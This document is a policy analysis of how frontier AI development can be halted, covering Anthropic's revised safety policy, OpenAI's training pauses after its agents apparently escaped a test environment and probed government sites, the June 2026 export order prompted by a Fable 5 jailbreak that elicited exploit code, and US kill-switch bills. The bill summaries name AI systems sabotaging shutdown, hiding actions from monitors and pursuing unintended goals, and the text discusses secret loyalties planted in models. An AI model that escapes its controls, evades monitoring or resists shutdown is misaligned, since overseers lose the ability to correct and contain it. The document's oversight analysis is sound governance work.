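The replacement relies mainly on public disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and promises a risk report every three to six months. It says that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but calls them "no hard commitments", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals once models reach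 the policy's threshold for automated research. A firm duty to stop at that point would be more useful against a secret loyalty.

Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped some work in the summer and delayed its next model in November. But without the pledge, outsiders had less to hold the company to.

The White House accord of 29 September did little to change this. Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could help to verify a pause, but the accord gives them no power to order one. Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

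### What became of coordinated pausing

A developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), published by GovAI, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop together:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers are told, and pause related work of their own.
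4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each did something like this internally, without the third step, in response to their own incidents and by their own standards. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

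The idea came back in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, but the delay he announced in November applied only to Anthropic.

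### Should companies decide for themselves?

Speed is the best argument for leaving the decision to developers. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as it found the problem, whereas a regulator would first have had to hear about it. Developers also know their own systems, and OpenAI needed detailed knowledge of its network to decide which workloads could safely resume. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure environments. An official with less knowledge might have stopped that research along with everything else.

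However, stopping is expensive, and the company that pays for it also decides how long it lasts. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring will keep using compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The pause also delayed Astra by some weeks. In August, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced its longer delay 11 days after its stock-market debut, which raised $81 billion and made a delay easier to afford.

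Companies have handled restarts worse than stops. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient in August, and an agent escaped 23 days after the largest run restarted. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI tested its defences harder before the October restart, but it still judged the results itself.

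A sensible arrangement would let developers stop immediately on their own judgement but require an independent body to approve the restart. That would deal with a developer who is careless or in a hurry, but not with one who never intends to stop. In that case, someone outside the company would need the authority to order the halt, which is why some of the bills that followed the Hugging Face incident matter here.

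## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government made a leading developer withdraw its best models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

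Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic had released three days before the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### What stopped, and for whom

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times (2026). US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad.

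| From | General public (Fable 5) | Outside partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic's foreign staff | Anthropic's American staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available | Partners in Anthropic's own programme | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 12 June | Off | Off | Barred from both models | No licence needed |
| 26 June | Off | US institutions on a government-approved list | Mythos 5 only | No licence needed |
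| 1 July | Available | US institutions, with others to follow in coordination with the government | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The order stopped access to two finished models by requiring a licence to transfer them. Anthropic could still train new models, and during the suspension it trained a new safety classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

Within Anthropic, only foreign staff stopped using the models. Neither of the company's two public statements covers how much its American staff used them in the meantime, though testing the new classifier presumably meant running Fable 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a control of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

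For anyone worried about concentrated power, this is close to the worst combination, because the developer kept a model that the public had lost.

### Who decided, and on what finding

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review.

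Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

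Lutnick cited the risk from foreign military intelligence in his letter, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the order, said the letter contained no specific details. Anthropic understood the real concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Mythos partners closely linked to China.

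Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see what finding justified the order, and Commerce has not published the evaluation.

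The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. But Amodei spoke to senior officials several times that day, so the dispute may partly be about what they told him.

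### How Commerce could check

Anyone could see that the models had disappeared from Anthropic's public services, but only the company's own records could show whether its foreign employees had stopped using them. Lutnick's letter relied on the threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" to secure compliance. That threat was a strong incentive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but it would have been weaker for a chief executive who expected soon to be beyond the reach of prosecutors.

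### How access came back

The order applied "until further notice" and set no condition for ending it, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. Its technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor, these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and nothing changed for Fable 5.

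Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement it promised more:

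- Designated government partners would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- Anthropic staff would work alongside government evaluators while they tested those models.
- A significant amount of Anthropic's compute would go to government testing and research.
- Officials would see the company's reports on threats before publication.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. The letter also set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order and so had an interest in criticising the settlement, but a reader of the letter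 could confirm these gaps.

### Who oversaw Commerce

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether models from other developers had the same abilities, what criteria would end the order and who in the administration would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. In July, Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that licences do. This answered the members only in part, because the process they had asked about comes from the law's section on emerging technologies, which Commerce had also relied on.

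The courts never ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

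The main legal doubt is whether remote access to a model counts as an export. Sending a model's weights to a foreign company looks much like exporting any other technology, because the company can then run its own copy. An ordinary user only sends a prompt and gets a reply, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

BIS itself had long treated these cases differently. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such access under export law. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access.

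*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, adds an argument based on how the export rules treat software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though someone can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort. Commerce could argue that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat session one.

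Commerce has a better argument if it focuses on the model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. Working attack code from a model might therefore count as technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular outputs. It also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the rule on military intelligence names specific countries. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, whose terms are harder to defend than the framework.

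Even if read broadly, export law is a poor tool for stopping training. The Commerce Department could restrict the foreign researchers who help build models, which would badly hurt any frontier developer. But a company with enough American staff could keep training and using models in the United States.

### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so in that respect it covers more than the export rules do. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. IEEPA would also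 be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training a model in an American data centre, unless the government could identify a foreign interest in the work.

The Supreme Court set a further limit in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. The administration had imposed tariffs by relying on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports. The court held that this power does not include tariffs, which are not in the act's long list of powers. Because the case was about taxing trade, the decision leaves the power to block transactions in place. But it suggests the court would be sceptical of a president who claimed authority over domestic AI research from a general word.

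Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to ensure that industry produced what the armed forces needed. It lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, allocate materials and facilities, and collect information from industry. In 2023, President Biden used the information power to order developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in 2025. None of these powers lets a president forbid training. A president could try to stop it indirectly by ordering cloud companies to give defence work priority on their chips, which would leave developers with less compute. But that compute would then go to the government, so this would be a bad safeguard against concentrated power.

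A president might also order a halt without relying on a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to do so, and an order to stop training would face the same objection.

### The government's security case

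The government had good reason to take the models seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak had given Fable 5's users the same abilities, waiting for a public hearing would have given attackers time to use them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

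The case for acting on this particular jailbreak is much weaker. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If they were right, taking Fable 5 offline removed very little of what attackers could do.

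A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. The think tank CEPA says the order came within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. New evidence can justify reversing an approval, but a day leaves little time to check whether other models could do the same thing.

### The Cato Institute's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive has far too much discretion over AI companies, whatever its reasons in June. There is no published threshold for when a developer risks losing a model. Officials don't have to publish their reasons, and the developer has no right of appeal. A president could therefore withdraw a model because he considered it "too woke" and cite a security risk or a lack of cooperation instead. Cato adds that companies can hardly negotiate voluntary agreements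 freely when the government can impose such penalties.

Officials have since made that threat openly. Kessler told the House that developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. He was referring to developers that don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets them show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In October, weeks after the White House accord, Emil Michael, a senior defence official and member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, said he would use export controls and other powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

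Companies can go to court even when the government doesn't publish its reasons, as Legion did, so Cato is wrong to claim that they can't. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An order can also do serious damage and end before any judge considers it, as this one did.

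Cato focuses mainly on punishment, but the same power could also reward a favoured company. For several days in late June, Lutnick's approved list determined which outside organisations could use the best hacking model available. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests the administration was not targeting only Anthropic. Altman accepted the need for safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials who choose the customers can arrange the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about, without stopping any developer.

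### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration when the order arrived. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department cancelled a $200 million deal, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The department later made a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work.

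In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began looking for other suppliers, Fortune (2026) reports. Rozenshtein considers that designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still challenging it in court in July. The government also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI it buys however it chooses, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

One remedy Forethought's programme suggested was using contracts to stop governments from seizing power with AI, and surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the most obvious ways to do that. Anthropic tried to limit both uses by contract and lost the contract. The administration then used one of its powers over suppliers to pressure the company. A developer with less money, or one that depended more on government work, might have given in.

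The export order is less clearly part of the same campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. A security concern probably prompted the order, and the hostility may have made officials quicker to act on it. The dispute with the Department of War has lasted longer. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in October.

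### Improvising a halt with laws written for something else

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time, and both models were offline within hours. The United States can therefore already pause public access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, even if the legal basis for doing so is doubtful.

This capability is poorly suited to most other purposes. Commerce used a law about foreigners, so its order barred a French hospital and a Canadian employee from using the models, but not an American chief executive. The law also doesn't require an outside check of the developer's internal work. If auditors suspected that Anthropic had built a secret loyalty into Mythos 5, an order like this would withhold the model from the public but let the suspects continue using it.

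Commerce also had no rule for ending the order, so it had to bargain. The concessions it won may improve security, but they include early access to future models and a share of a private company's compute. A head of state who wanted those things for himself could get them the same way, by ordering a stop and negotiating its end.

Developers may also become less willing to cooperate. Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and ten days later Commerce acted against a model that the government had tested. The Transformer article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* said the administration had reached for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access now depended on Washington.

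Some of these problems have modest solutions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that developers know in advance which models might need a licence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for an intermediate step before a complete shutdown. Other problems need legislation, which the bills now before Congress are meant to provide. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, and days before the order Amodei had called for one that relied on outside assessment and included protection against political favouritism. But even a carefully drafted power over deployment would leave a developer free to train a dangerous model and use it in private.

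## Bills in the US Congress: who may order a stop

Four proposals would replace improvised orders like the one in June with a law written for the purpose. They differ most in who decides whether to order a stop. Two House bills would give that decision to a cabinet secretary, and a draft Anthropic has circulated would give it to a federal judge. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide in advance by banning superintelligence, which they define roughly as AI that can match or outperform people across a broad range of mental work.

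### Where the bills stand

None of the four bills is law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the longer *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also covers safety audits and incident reports. Mother Jones reported in August that neither bill had come to a committee vote, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

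Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and published a short summary. Common Dreams reports that they introduced it that month, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, from mid-September, lists it among bills not yet formally introduced. Anthropic shared its draft privately with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

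A fifth bill may have better prospects than any of these. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been working on it, and Semafor called it the only viable option before 2027. The senators had not released the text when Semafor reported this, so it is unclear whether the bill would let anyone order a stop. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

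### How each order would work

The table compares the four designs. It relies on press and law-firm accounts for Anthropic's draft and on the sponsors' summary for the Sanders and Casar bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Those earning at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took over $100 million of compute to develop | Any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers | Any person or entity |
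| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | For the ban, what a system can do; the pause needs no trigger |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Congress, then a new cabinet-level agency |
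| Scope | Mainly running the model and access to it | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Development and release |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at Commerce; courts generally only after a final order | Presumably to a higher court | Not in the summary |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit reported | Ban permanent; pause until the agency has rules in place |
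| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million for other violations | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Presumably contempt of court | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |

Under the Kill Switch Act, four kinds of event count as a covered incident, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
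- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend ("loss of control").

After finding that one of these has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, from suspending one user to shutting the whole system down. The company must keep the model's weights and activity records, warn its users and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The bill sets no condition for ending an order.

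The Act would do little about a company's private use of its own model. On a literal reading, it covers a company only for a system that outsiders can use and that earned $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model that a company keeps for itself would meet neither condition, and a new release, such as Fable 5 in June, would not meet the revenue condition. Homeland Security could close these gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

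The FRONTIER Act covers private use explicitly, and it sets out a longer procedure:

1. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hire a licensed independent assessor, which reports at least every six months. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral.
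2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing at Commerce, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A decision must follow within 30 days of the request.
4. To continue the stop beyond 45 days, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
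5. Every order states what would end it. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the risk has passed.

These orders also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade an order with a little extra training. An order can be limited to particular people or uses. If auditors suspected that a chief executive had built a secret loyalty into a model, the Secretary could bar the company's leadership from using it while the auditors continued to examine it. None of the stops that companies or the government made in 2026 did this.

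### The sponsors' case and Adam Thierer's objections

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. It cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. It also presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the June order, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law".

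The text fits neither event well. The break-in happened during a test, so OpenAI could claim the exemption for structured testing, although its agents had left the controlled environment. In June, the worry was a jailbreak, and nobody had reported an attack that would count as a covered incident. Officials who wanted to act before any harm occurred would still have needed the export law.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders and Casar argue that developers can't be trusted to stop themselves. They quote pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and claim that none of the companies has taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training, but their doubt about the pledges is reasonable, since Anthropic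 had already withdrawn its own.

The Kill Switch Act's most prominent critic is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. The bill's reporting deadline supports his argument. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to Sanders's office. Homeland Security might therefore not hear about a similar breach for nearly a month. Casper, the safety researcher who doubts that companies have rehearsed a shutdown, told Mother Jones that the proposed switches couldn't stop a model that had copied itself onto other people's servers. Thierer's objection has less force when officials already know about the danger and the developer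 refuses to act; in June, both models were offline within hours.

Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. This argument is less convincing for the Kill Switch Act, which requires an ability that companies may not have today. It would be a greater concern under the FRONTIER Act, where a developer could treat a good report from its assessor as all the safety it needs.

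He also points out that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so a stop could put American companies at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage would depend on how long the stop lasted. A 45-day stop would use up only part of the six- or seven-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, but a stop with no end date could use up all of it.

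Thierer's most serious objection is that a mandated switch over a communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and a threat to free speech. Reason notes that similar concerns helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. The text of the new bill supports his objection more than he claims. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An administration could use that power against a newspaper or an opposition campaign that relied on the model, without cutting off anyone else.

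### An executive who wants to punish a rival

Suppose a president wants to hurt a developer that has refused to cooperate, as Anthropic refused the Department of War. Under the Kill Switch Act, the easiest trigger to use would be that the system concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, because this requires no harm. Frontier developers have had enough trouble with agents evading their controls that a determined Secretary could probably find an example at any of them. The order would take effect immediately. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but five days without a reply would count as a refusal. It could also go to the appeals court, which is a real protection, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

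The FRONTIER Act makes it harder to order a stop on a pretext. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of each order within three days and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

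The weak point is the provisional stage. For up to 45 days, courts may review the order only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A company that believed it was being punished for its politics would probably have to wait for court review. The Secretary chooses the official who hears its case at Commerce, and only final orders have to be published. The June order lasted 18 days. A vindictive Secretary could keep a rival's best model offline for more than twice as long, extract concessions and let the order lapse without making a formal finding.

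In return, the bill would bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But the protection depends on the stated reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Commerce Secretary could argue that this is a separate ground.

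Anthropic's draft offers the best protection against this misuse. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. A Secretary with a weak case would therefore lose in court before any model was suspended.

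A false accusation would do a developer far more harm under the Sanders and Casar bill, because the new agency would supervise the destruction of prohibited systems, and the developer could not get its model back as it could after a mistaken suspension. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The agency would have to decide which models meet that description, and some already on the market might. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

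### An executive who wants to spare an ally

Officials could also misuse the power to order a stop by declining to use it. The two House bills allow a Secretary to order a stop but do not require it, and Anthropic's draft apparently does not require Commerce to go to court. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could ignore an incident reported by a friendly company. Congress would receive a report only if the Secretary issued an order.

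The FRONTIER Act does more to expose inaction, because an assessor must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. State attorneys general can sign up to receive assessors' reports and referrals, so an ignored referral might become known. They could sue a developer that breached its duties to its assessor, but only the Secretary could order an emergency stop. The Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses assessors, without Senate approval. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the further criticism stated in its title, and an office with few staff would be easier for a Secretary to control or neglect.

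This bill also requires developers to report many more events than the government could act on. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result as a system that can "see a lot, but still only act on large events". This limit on action protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also give a Secretary a respectable excuse for not acting against an ally.

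Anthropic's draft is weakest here. Evaluators would report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but only Commerce could go to the judge. If the Commerce Secretary favoured the developer, the judge would never hear the case, and the draft would bar other officials from stepping in. The draft's protection against a spiteful president would then shield developers who are friends of the president.

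An outright ban is better in this respect because it applies without anyone having to issue an order. But a friendly attorney general could still decline to prosecute, and the temporary pause would allow favouritism in other ways. The pause would last until the new agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. A president could extend it by leaving the agency's top post empty, or end it quickly with rules that only a favoured company could meet.

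It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the government. The summary bars any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. "Entity" might overcome that presumption, but a bill meant to stop anyone from building such a system should name federal agencies.

### Secretary or judge

A cabinet secretary can act quickly and has officials who work on AI, whereas a judge would have to learn the case from the parties. But federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders within hours when they must, so a secretary's advantage in speed is limited. The executive branch may also lack expertise. Mother Jones reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI. He later joined OpenAI.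 Both a secretary and a judge would depend heavily on independent evaluators.

A judge's main advantage is independence, because a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses an improper order but not a federal judge. That makes a judge a better check on a false accusation, although courts tend to defer to the executive when it claims a threat to national security. Independence doesn't help with inaction, because courts decide only the cases that someone brings them.

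Combining two routes to a stop would deal with both misuses better than any of the four proposals. The Secretary could order an immediate stop that lapsed after a week unless a judge confirmed it, instead of keeping the courts out for up to 45 days. If the Secretary did nothing, the assessor, or a state attorney general who had received its findings, could take the case to the same judge. The FRONTIER Act already provides for assessors, referrals and a designated court, so its sponsors could make this change without redesigning the bill. An attorney general from the opposing party might use the second route to harass a president's allies, but the judge would still have to agree.

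### A developer drafting rules for its own industry

Since the June order, Anthropic has had an obvious interest in a law that requires a judge's approval. That interest is legitimate, but lawmakers should read the draft as the work of a company it would regulate.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because they were too new to turn into legislation.

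The draft is narrower than those proposals. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June covered biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. It omits AI-accelerated AI development, the stage at which Forethought's plotter would insert a secret loyalty. Anthropic had proposed covering that category four months earlier, so it was not too new to include.

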